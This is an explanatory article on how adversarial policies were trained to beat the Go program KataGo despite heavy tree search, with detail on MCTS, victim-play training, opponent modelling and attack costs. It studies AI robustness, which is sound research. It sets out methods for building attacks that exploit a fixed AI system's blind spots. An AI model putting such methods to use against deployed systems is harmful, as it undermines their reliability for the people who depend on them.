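# Tree search and self-reflection as defences at inference time, and how adversarial policies get past them

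## What inference-time search is, and what it is asked to defend against

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained system uses to make a single decision, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). At minimum, the system runs its input through a neural network once and acts on the output. With more computation, it can simulate what might follow from each available action, as chess and Go programs do. It can also use self-reflection, in which a model writes an assessment of its own draft or attempt and then revises it. Language models now do both, and many also reason at length before they answer.

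Developers mostly use this computation to make systems stronger, but it could also serve as a defence. Learned networks make mistakes that nobody predicted, and a system that checks its first choice before acting should catch some of them. This idea has had an unusually hard test in the board game Go, where a program can simulate millions of continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program that loses to human amateurs but still won 72% of its games against the program KataGo when KataGo made ten million search steps per move.

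### KataGo and its search

KataGo is an open-source Go program, first released in 2019. Its creator, David Wu, started its training from random play and used no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the main training run, in which the program played 4.2 million games against itself in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own machines, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked had been trained for at least 15,000 processor-days.

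Two outputs of that network matter here. The policy network (strictly a "policy head", since it shares most of its layers with the rest) gives each possible next move a probability before any search, called the move's prior. The value head gives a value estimate, a learned prediction of who will win from a given position. During training, the policy learns to imitate the moves that search favoured, and the value estimate learns to match the actual results of games. The network therefore gradually learns to predict without search what it previously needed a search to find.

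The search itself is Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one position at a time and averages their value estimates to choose a move. One pass down the tree is a visit, and the number of visits per move is the search budget. A modest budget buys a great deal of strength. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, Wang and colleagues put KataGo without search at roughly 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits it reaches about 3,063, inside the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it is superhuman, and with 512 it stands at about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player of the time. (These figures come from chains of matches between programs, with some extrapolation, and they assume that strength is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The attack violates that assumption, though this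 is probably not a serious problem for the ratings, since ordinary opponents aren't built to violate it.)

Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and its network played at a professional level even without search. Because Go is adversarial, KataGo had trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. Wu had also already fixed several weaknesses known from other Go programs. Many of them misread "ladders", long chases across the board with almost no branching, which beginners learn early. KataGo's network gets the answer from a hand-coded module. Wang and colleagues argue that if an attack works even on KataGo, a broad range of other systems is probably vulnerable too. That inference is reasonable but not certain, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually fragile.

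### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19×19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a string, and any empty point next to a string is one of its liberties. A string with exactly one liberty is in atari. If the opponent fills that liberty on the next move, the whole string is captured and taken off the board, so a single capture late in the game can remove dozens of stones and reverse the result.

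*The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) reduces the game to ten rules, and two details in them are important. A move may not recreate an earlier board position. After a player places a stone, the opponent's strings without liberties come off first, then any of the player's own that have none.

That order explains which groups are safe. If White has surrounded a black group from outside and the group encloses a single empty point, White can play there. Neither the white stone nor the black group then has any liberties, and the black group comes off first. A group that encloses two separate points, called eyes, cannot be captured this way, as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains. A white stone in either eye has no liberties while the black group still has the other eye, so the stone captures only itself. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it cannot avoid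 capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

Computer Go also needs a stricter definition of "alive" that a program can verify. In *KataGo's Supported Go Rules*, a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes on every turn. The everyday sense of "alive" is weaker because it assumes that the owner answers threats correctly.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in a connected empty area that touches only their stones. White gets a few extra points (6.5 in the matches against KataGo) for moving second.

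Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The matches against KataGo used automatic scoring, which removes dead stones only inside areas that an algorithm can prove safe. Outside those areas, a dead stone still counts, and the empty points around it score for neither player if they connect to both colours. A player who passes too early can therefore lose a game that a human referee would have awarded to them. KataGo had trained under variants of these rules and received the rule settings as an input.

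The main attack targets a cyclic group, a group whose stones form a large closed ring, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside. Such rings are very rare in normal play. In the games that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker first built a small group that looked dead, let KataGo's stones grow around it, and then slowly surrounded the resulting ring from outside. The attacker could then capture the ring like any other string by filling its last liberty.

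The attacker gives away much of the board to set the trap, so either side can lose by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against a lightly patched KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, by margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

### Beating one player without playing well

Average-case performance is how well a system does across the situations and opponents it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the situations and opponents that are hardest for it. It is an open question whether improving average-case performance also improves worst-case performance. If it does, making systems more capable would also make them robust, and nobody would need to work on robustness separately.

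Rock-paper-scissors shows how a strategy that does well against some opponents can fail completely against another. A player who always picks rock breaks even on average against opponents who choose at random, and no strategy does better against them, but an opponent who notices the habit can win every round by picking paper.

Exploitability puts a number on this gap. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the expected payoff to an opponent who plays strategy $\pi$ against a fixed strategy $\sigma$, and let $v$ be what that opponent would get if both sides played optimally. Then

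$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma) - v.$$

With a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, optimal play has an exploitability of 0, and always picking rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, which is what an opponent wins on average by always playing paper.

Nobody can compute that maximum for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers can instead train an adversarial policy, which learns to beat one particular system, the victim, through legal actions. It doesn't have to play well in general. Its results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attacker might still exist.

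KataGo was certain to have some weakness, since optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but it was unclear how hard the weakness would be to find. There were decent reasons to expect it to be very hard. A program that trains against itself should find its own easy exploits and learn to stop them, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Practical self-play has no such guarantee, and it can cycle between strategies in non-transitive games, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would have made such cycling unlikely at KataGo's level.

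Wang and colleagues gave their attacker gray-box access, which meant it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output but could not read the weights. They also assumed that the victim stays fixed and does not learn from its defeats. Both conditions hold whenever an attacker can obtain a copy of the program, as with open-source or commercial software. Most earlier attacks on systems of this type tampered with what the victim observed, whereas this attacker could only place stones or pass.

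An attacker could beat KataGo simply by being a better Go player, without exploiting any particular flaw. One check is to compare the computation used in training, and the ring-building attacker used about 14% as much as KataGo. A more telling check is whether the results are non-transitive. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, which could not happen if skill at Go were a single quantity.

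The evidence for the three sides varies in quality. The attacker's wins over KataGo come from large numbers of games. KataGo's superiority to professionals is partly an inference: another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo then overtook ELF OpenGo. On the third side, a co-author who is a Go novice beat the ring-building attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also put the attacker on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and finished ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

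One flaw in the comparison with humans is that the attacker plans by predicting its opponent's replies, and it was still predicting KataGo's replies even when it played humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the attack transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. A generally strong player also would not need an accurate model of a beginner to beat one.

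### The hope, and what it requires

Wang and colleagues observe that most research on robustness had studied networks in isolation, even though extra computation around the network might help. They write that simulating alternatives at inference time and self-reflection "can improve system robustness". They cite Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning, and Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers. They say KataGo does a substantial amount of both simulation and self-reflection through MCTS.

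The description fits simulation exactly but fits self-reflection more loosely, because KataGo doesn't write critiques. In both MCTS and self-reflection, later judgements can overturn a first choice, and the same network supplies both the choice and the judgements.

Unlimited search would be certain to fulfil this hope, because a program could follow every line to the end of the game without any learned judgement. But ten million visits can cover only a tiny fraction of $10^{172}$ positions, so a real search relies on the priors to decide where to look and on the value estimates to judge the positions where it stops.

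Suppose KataGo's preferred move would allow the capture of its ring several turns later. The search can prevent this only if the tree contains the opponent's capturing sequence, even if the priors for those moves are tiny. Either the value estimates along that sequence have to reflect the danger, or the search has to reach the capture itself, after which the position is easy to judge. The low values from this line then have to outweigh the favourable averages elsewhere in the tree. All of this has to happen while KataGo still has a move that saves the ring.

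Self-reflection has similar requirements. The review has to catch errors in the draft, and often the same model produces both. This is plausible when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a sum or code that the system can run. It is less plausible when the model has misread the situation, since it may misread it again. The model also needs a better alternative to a bad draft, and it should leave good drafts alone. If an attacker controls some of the text the model reads during the review, the review has to withstand the attacker as well.

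All of these conditions are harder to meet against an adversary than when blunders occur by chance. Chance blunders are scattered, so a search that catches 99 in 100 of them will make a program far stronger against ordinary opponents. But an attacker who trains against the program can look for the remaining one and steer game after game towards it.

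## How tree search corrects a network's mistakes

### One visit, step by step

KataGo's search closely follows that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The tree consists of positions linked by moves. For each move, the program stores the prior, the number of visits that have gone through the move, and the average value those visits returned. A visit has four steps:

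1. Selection. Starting from the current position (the root), the program picks a move by a fixed rule, goes to the resulting position and picks again, until it picks a move that leads out of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation. It runs the network once on the new position, which yields priors for the moves available there and a value estimate. If the game is over at that position, the program skips the value estimate and scores the board by the rules.
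4. Backup. It carries the resulting value back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average now includes the new value.

The selection rule, called PUCT, picks the move $a$ in position $s$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the visits through $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the prior. $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits through $a$, and $N(s)$ is the total over all moves in $s$. The constant $c$ sets how much the program explores.

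The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high prior or that the search has hardly tried. A move's bonus shrinks when the move gets a visit and grows slowly when other moves do, so no move with a prior above zero stays untried forever. A bad move gets visits only when its bonus makes up for its poor average. If its average trails the best move's by $\Delta$, it receives roughly $cP\sqrt{N}/\Delta$ of the first $N$ visits, so its share shrinks as $N$ grows.

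On the opponent's turns in the tree, the program reverses the rule, so the simulated opponent tends to pick whichever replies found so far are most damaging to the player at the root.

The program also needs a provisional value for moves it hasn't tried. AlphaGo Zero gives them the value of an even game. KataGo, as Wang and colleagues describe it, starts from the value of the position before the move and subtracts a penalty that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. So once KataGo has tried the moves its network favours, it is slower to try the rest.

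When the search budget runs out, the program chooses its move by visit counts rather than average values. In its strongest setting, AlphaGo Zero plays the move with the most visits.

### Correcting a shallow error

Suppose KataGo is far ahead on the board, but a few of the opponent's dead stones remain inside its territory. It can capture them or pass. The network gives passing a prior of 0.6 and capturing 0.3, and it estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 0.99 after a pass and 0.90 after a capture. Without search, KataGo would pass. But if the opponent then passes too, the game ends, automatic scoring counts the dead stones as live, and KataGo loses, which has a value of 0.

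Here is what the search does with $c = 1$ and a provisional value of 0.5 for untried moves, if the opponent's pass is the first reply it tries:

| Visit | Path | Value returned | Average for passing (visits) | Average for capturing (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root only | – | – | – |
| 2 | pass | 0.99 | 0.99 (1) | – |
| 3 | pass, opponent passes | 0 | 0.495 (2) | – |
| 4 | capture | 0.90 | 0.495 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
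| 5 | capture | 0.90 | 0.495 (2) | 0.90 (2) |
| 6 | capture | 0.90 | 0.495 (2) | 0.90 (3) |

After two visits, the average for passing has halved to 0.495, well below the 0.90 for capturing. The visit counts change slightly more slowly, so a program that stopped after the fourth visit would still pass, because passing has two visits and capturing has one. By the sixth visit, capturing is ahead. If the search continues and keeps following the opponent's pass as the reply, passing gets only about 7 of the first 100 visits below the root.

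This error is easy to correct because a single reply refutes the move and the value of 0 comes from the rules rather than the network. If the network had given the opponent's pass a tiny prior, the search would have needed more visits to find it.

### Why search usually improves on the raw policy

Like KataGo, AlphaGo Zero gains a lot from search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated its network at 3,055 Elo when it played the move with the highest prior, and at 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's rating rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of visits, at a similar rate for weaker and stronger networks. They extrapolate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points for one early network, or roughly 150 points per doubling.

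Search can correct a network's mistakes partly because a position is often easier to judge a few moves later, when a fight has been resolved or the game is over. It also averages the network's evaluations over many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. The strongest chess programs had long used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays the move with the best evaluation, so a single wildly wrong evaluation can determine the value at the root. In Monte Carlo tree search, errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree if they point in different directions, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the network makes throughout the subtree.

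The network's priors help by concentrating the search on a few moves. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for the alpha-beta program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed more exactly what the visit counts compute. The share of visits that each move receives approximately solves

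$$\max_y \; \sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y),$$

where $y$ is a probability distribution over moves and $\mathrm{KL}(P,y)$ measures how far $y$ departs from the priors. The search thus looks for moves with high averages and pays a price for disagreeing with the network. Once the visits well outnumber the legal moves, the weight $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times more search cuts the network's pull on the decision about tenfold.

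This analysis also explains why very small searches can perform poorly. Grill and colleagues point out that when a search finds a good move late, it may need many more visits before the counts reflect it, as in the fourth row of the table. A small search may also never try the move.

According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. The estimates have to rank the important moves correctly once the search has looked a little way ahead, but they don't have to be accurate everywhere.

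### How training feeds the search back into the network

AlphaZero-style training turns these corrections into lasting changes to the network. During self-play, the program records the share of visits $\pi$ that each move received in every position, and later the result of the game, $z$. It then adjusts the network's priors $p$ and value estimate $v$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

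plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the value estimate and the second trains the priors. In the example above, 100 visits would push the prior for passing from 0.6 towards 0.07, and the next round of search would start from that better network.

During training, AlphaGo Zero gives random noise a 25% weight in the priors at the root to help the search find moves that the network neglects.

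Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proved a version of this improvement. If the value estimates where the search stops are off by at most $\varepsilon_0$, then after $n$ visits the search's estimate at the root is off by about $\delta\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$, for some $\delta$ below 1. A learner that generalises from these improved estimates can then repeat the process. Their setting differs from KataGo's because they used a nearest-neighbour learner instead of a neural network. They also discounted future rewards, which shrinks errors as they pass back to the root, whereas the result of a Go game is not discounted.

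In practice, training corrects errors only in positions that self-play reaches, or in positions similar enough for the network to generalise. If KataGo never sets a certain trap in self-play, its network gets little training in avoiding it.

### The pass-adversary

Wang and colleagues' first successful attack, before the ring-building one, exploited an error much like the one in the example. They trained this "pass-adversary" against KataGo playing without search, using about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

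The adversary secures a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, and its remaining stones prevent KataGo from scoring much of the rest.

KataGo's value estimate was completely wrong in these games. In a sample of 250, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, the network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

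Networks can learn to evaluate such positions. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network failed because the games looked very different from its self-play.

To check that passing caused the losses, the researchers barred KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left, and the adversary lost all 1,600 games. But the ban also forced KataGo to play into some standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones and passing can be the right move. Another adversary learned to exploit this.

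Search fixed the problem without any special rule. The pass-adversary had trained with a simplified model of its victim, which assumes that KataGo plays straight from its policy network. With that model, its win rate fell to 15.3% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and giving the adversary more visits didn't help. Wang and colleagues also tried an exact model, which runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. This raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits to 87.8%, but it won only 8% of games at 16 visits, and the attack failed at 32 visits or more.

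The gap between 15.3% and 87.8% suggests that at 8 visits KataGo would still pass wrongly in many positions, and that the attacker mostly needed to predict which ones. At 16 visits, few such positions apparently remained. Wang and colleagues' web page *Pass attack* puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits. All of these visit counts are well below the roughly 128 at which KataGo becomes superhuman, so a small amount of search removed a weakness that remained after thousands of processor-days of training.

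Simpler attacks stopped working with even less search. Wang and colleagues wrote several scripts that follow fixed strategies without learning, such as placing stones at random near the edge, filling the board in a spiral, or mirroring the opponent's moves. Each script also passes whenever that would win the game. The edge script won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of the extra points White receives. An older KataGo network lost every game to the edge script and to one that played entirely at random. But none of the scripts worked well against either network once it used 4 visits.

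### Does a win by a scoring rule count?

Some commentators objected that the pass-adversary wins on a technicality, since KataGo would win easily under human scoring. On this view, KataGo passes because its training or settings make it play more like a human, and the attack shows only that human and computer scoring differ.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The matches used a version of the rules that was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo has optional features that encourage human-style passing, but the researchers had switched them off.

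A network that predicts a 99.5% chance of winning just before a near-certain loss has made a serious error, whatever one thinks of the scoring rule. Critics can still doubt that the flaw matters, and as far as KataGo's usefulness as a Go program is concerned, they seem right. Such positions may be so rare in self-play that learning about them isn't worth the network's capacity, especially when a few visits of search solve the problem. The ring-building attack avoids the dispute over scoring because it captures KataGo's stones on the board.

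### The guarantee, and what it assumes

The idea that an unlimited search would find the best move also has a formal version for MCTS. The classic result is from 2006, when Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced an algorithm called UCT. It treats each position in the tree as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player has to balance trying new machines against using the best one so far. In place of the PUCT bonus, UCT uses one proportional to

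$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

with no learned prior. Their theorem says that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of visits grows. The intuition is that UCT never stops exploring, so it eventually notices any move that it has underrated. It also spends a growing share of its visits on the best moves, so the averages approach the values under optimal play.

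Shah and colleagues found a gap in the original proof. It relied on an independence condition that doesn't hold, because the payoffs at one position depend on choices the search is still revising further down the tree. They proved convergence for a modified bonus, proportional to $N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}$. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which grows as $N(s)^{1/2}/N(s,a)$, has a similar form but isn't covered by the proof. Their result applied to environments where each action has only one possible outcome. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits Cömer and colleagues with extending the analysis to random outcomes in 2025.

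The 2006 theorem assumes that the decision problem has finite length, rewards are bounded, and the search can simulate the true consequences of any action. Go satisfies all three assumptions. AlphaGo Zero, for example, cuts games off after 722 moves and uses the exact rules to generate positions, detect the end of the game and compute the score.

Search needs an exact simulator because it finds the best move in the game it simulates. In the passing example, search corrected the network only because the simulator scored the double pass as a loss. If the simulator had removed dead stones before scoring, as human players do, more search would have confirmed that passing was fine under those rules, even though it loses under the rules of the match.

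The remaining assumption is an unlimited budget, which makes the guarantee of little use in practice. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with $B$ moves per position and $D$ moves to the end, the number of visits it needed to find the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$. With 2 moves per position and 20 moves to the end, that is on the order of a thousand visits. If the same scaling held with 300 moves per position, looking just 8 moves ahead would take about 8 billion visits, hundreds of times more than the largest search in the matches against KataGo. KataGo manages with far fewer visits because its priors let it skip nearly all of those moves.

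## How an adversary is trained against a player that searches

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a method they call victim-play, which keeps most of KataGo's self-play method but makes the opponent a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions where it was the one to move, since training on KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

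*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that a frozen victim never adapts and is effectively part of the environment, so an adversary can be trained against it with standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The best possible policy in that environment is a best response to the victim, the strategy that reaches the maximum in the definition of exploitability.

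The adversary's network starts from random weights because an attacker with gray-box access cannot copy KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than just become a stronger Go player. The network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

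A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and if it always loses, the results don't show which of its moves were better. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict things besides the result, such as which player will own each point at the end, and it can learn these from games it lost.

### Simulating the actual opponent

The adversary also searches, with 600 visits per move in the main experiments, but ordinary MCTS would model its opponent wrongly. It would use the adversary's own network to look for the opponent's most damaging reply. This works in self-play, where the opponent is the same network, but not in victim-play, where the adversary wins by reaching positions that KataGo handles badly.

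Suppose the adversary can threaten KataGo's ring, exactly one reply saves the ring, and KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of 5%. Against KataGo without search, the threat works 95% of the time. If the adversary used ordinary MCTS, its search would find the saving reply, visit it more and more often, and rate the threat as a failure, so the adversary would avoid its best trap.

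Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) corrects this by using a model of KataGo to select moves on KataGo's turns in the tree. On the adversary's turns, it still uses the PUCT rule. Wang and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in how closely the model copies KataGo.

A-MCTS-S (for "sample") is the simplified model described earlier, which draws each reply at random from KataGo's priors. In the example, about 5% of the visits would go to the saving reply, and the average for the threat would come out near 0.95, its true value. The averages and visit counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over, because the adversary's network never trains on those positions. A-MCTS-S needs the least compute of the versions, and both the pass-adversary and the ring-building "cyclic adversary" trained with it.

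KataGo averages its priors over several of the board's eight rotations and reflections, both when it plays without search and at the root of a search. A-MCTS-S++ copies this when it simulates the victim. The simulation takes up to eight times as much compute, but the cyclic adversary did no better with A-MCTS-S++ than with A-MCTS-S.

A-MCTS-R (for "recursive") models the victim exactly, by running a KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. If that search uses the same settings as the real victim, its predictions can be wrong only because of randomness in KataGo's search and choice of move. But this multiplies the adversary's compute by the victim's search budget, so an adversary with 600 visits would need up to about 2.5 million simulated visits per move against a victim that uses 4,096.

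Because of the compute this takes, even the training against a searching KataGo used A-MCTS-S, which models the victim without search. A-MCTS-S therefore tends to underestimate such a victim. In the example, KataGo might find the saving reply every time with a few hundred visits, while the adversary's simulation would still have the threat working in 95% of cases. The attack probably still works because the adversary learns its value estimates from real games, in which KataGo does search. If KataGo avoids a trap by searching, the adversary loses, and its network learns to rate the positions leading there lower.

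Timbers and colleagues note more generally that a wrong opponent model weakens the attack but doesn't invalidate it, because the win rate is measured in games against the real victim and is still a lower bound on exploitability.

Wang and colleagues also propose, for future work, a way to account for search that takes less compute. An attacker could fine-tune a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves that KataGo actually plays against the adversary. This would take no more compute per move than A-MCTS-S, but the attacker would need access to the weights. An attacker without that access could train a predictor from random weights, though this would probably take tens of millions of examples or more.

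### Does a better model of the victim help?

Switching from A-MCTS-S to A-MCTS-R greatly improved the pass-adversary's results at 8 victim visits, as described in the previous section. It also helped an early version of the cyclic adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. That version won all its test games with A-MCTS-R and did worse with A-MCTS-S++. The final version did so well with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R couldn't improve on it against victims with up to 128 visits, and testing A-MCTS-R against larger searches took too much compute.

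Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether simulating a small part of the victim's search would help. They started from 50 games in which the adversary, using S++, played KataGo with a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, found that in five of the nine it had held a winning position. It had already trapped a ring, and then made a mistake that let KataGo break out. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of these games and ran A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated victim search:

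| Simulated victim visits | Positions where the adversary found a correct move (of 5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

When the adversary simulated the victim with 100 visits, a ten-thousandth of the real victim's budget, it avoided three of the five blunders. This simulation adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is small compared with the victim's million.

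Five positions is a very small sample, and because the adversary had blundered in all of them, the test would have missed any positions where the recursive model makes a good move worse. The researchers also tested full games, which don't have this problem, by running a weaker version of the adversary against KataGo with 8,192 visits for 48 games at each level of simulated search. The win rate tended to rise with more simulation, though not at every step. So the benefit is probably real but modest, and the main results, which used A-MCTS-S, may somewhat understate what an attacker could achieve against a victim with a large search budget.

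### The curriculum

A new adversary loses every game, and a better opponent model doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues instead trained the adversary against weak victims first, moving to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so old checkpoints (copies of the network saved earlier in training) can serve as the weaker victims.

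The pass-adversary trained against six KataGo checkpoints in turn, all playing without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The threshold for moving to the next checkpoint was a 50% win rate.

The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. KataGo played all of them with the ban on early passing, which forced the new adversary to find another weakness. The first victim was a very early checkpoint with a network as small as the adversary's own. The adversary faced 11 checkpoints without search, ending with the strongest network. After that, only the victim's search budget changed, roughly doubling at each stage from 2 visits to 131,072. The threshold rose to 75% once the victim began to search.

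KataGo's performance at a million or ten million visits is therefore a test of search budgets well beyond anything the adversary trained against.

Different checkpoints have different weaknesses, so training against them in sequence doesn't produce one increasingly general attack. As the pass-adversary specialised in the strongest network, its win rate against the first checkpoint in its curriculum fell to about 22%. The versions of the cyclic adversary that beat the earliest checkpoint did poorly against later ones. The early stages may mostly teach the adversary enough Go to get useful results from its games, and it may learn the particular exploit later.

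The starting weights may also affect which weakness an attacker finds. The adversary that exploited the passing ban through seki started from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. Its attack worked only against KataGo with the ban, whereas the cyclic adversary also beats KataGo without it.

### What the attacks cost

Wang and colleagues measured training costs in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on an Nvidia V100 processor:

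| | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million |
| KataGo | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

The figure for KataGo is an estimate. An earlier, documented stage of its training took 6,730 GPU-days, and the researchers scaled this up by the amount of training data that volunteers added afterwards. They treat the result as a lower bound because the volunteers' games used more search and, on average, larger networks. If that's right, the true shares are somewhat smaller than those in the table. (KataGo can reuse stored network evaluations, and if the volunteers' games did this much more often, the bound might not hold.)

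The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but used a much larger percentage of the computation that KataGo's training did. Each game takes more computation as the victim's search budget grows, and the victim searched extremely heavily in the last stages of the curriculum. On average, a training game for the cyclic adversary took about ten times as much computation as one for the pass-adversary.

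Search protects KataGo partly by increasing the compute needed to train an adversary against it. But this favours the attacker in the long run, because the attacker only has to train the adversary once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

An attacker could also have stopped training earlier. After about 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary won 94% of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits. The remaining roughly one thousand GPU-days raised its win rate against that victim by less than two percentage points.

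### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, independently developed a very similar method to measure exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. The method learns what they call an approximate best response. It combines AlphaZero-style training with a search that uses the victim's own policy on the victim's turns. It also works in games with hidden information, such as poker, where the search samples the cards the victim might hold according to how likely they are under the victim's policy.

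The researchers checked the method in games where they could compute the exact answer. Against an opponent that moved at random, the learned response earned at least 95% of the best achievable reward in most of the games they tried. Against stronger strategies that approximated optimal play, it also came close to the exact answer in several small games. The lower bound can therefore be quite tight, at least in small games, but the same check can't be run in Go.

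In Go, the victims were two versions of AlphaZero, each searching with 800 simulations, or visits, per move. One version's value network learned from the final results of games, and the other's from estimates 25 steps ahead. The 25-step version was clearly stronger, and the other won only about 23% of the games between them. But the 25-step version was easier to exploit, as the learned response won roughly 40% of its games against it, compared with 20% against the weaker version. This is a direct example of better average-case performance alongside worse worst-case performance, but it isn't conclusive, because the 40% and 20% win rates are lower bounds and a better attacker might reverse the order.

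The learned response won far more often when it was trained with a curriculum. It trained first against AlphaZero with 1 simulation, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues put the resulting win rate at around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Even 65% is well above the 20% and 40% from training without a curriculum. Those lower results alone would have made AlphaZero with search seem much more robust than it is.

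It is hard to say how strong this AlphaZero was, because it is proprietary and Wang and colleagues couldn't test it against KataGo. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, depending on which program or player they used for comparison.

### Adding stones that don't matter

Another way to attack a searching player is to look directly for positions it gets wrong, without training an opponent. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and looked for cases where the program switched from a good move to an obvious blunder.

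The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as an "examiner" to decide which stones make no difference. A stone counts as meaningless if adding it changes the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1 and it lies in territory that already clearly belongs to one side. The examiner might also misjudge the altered position, so they gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

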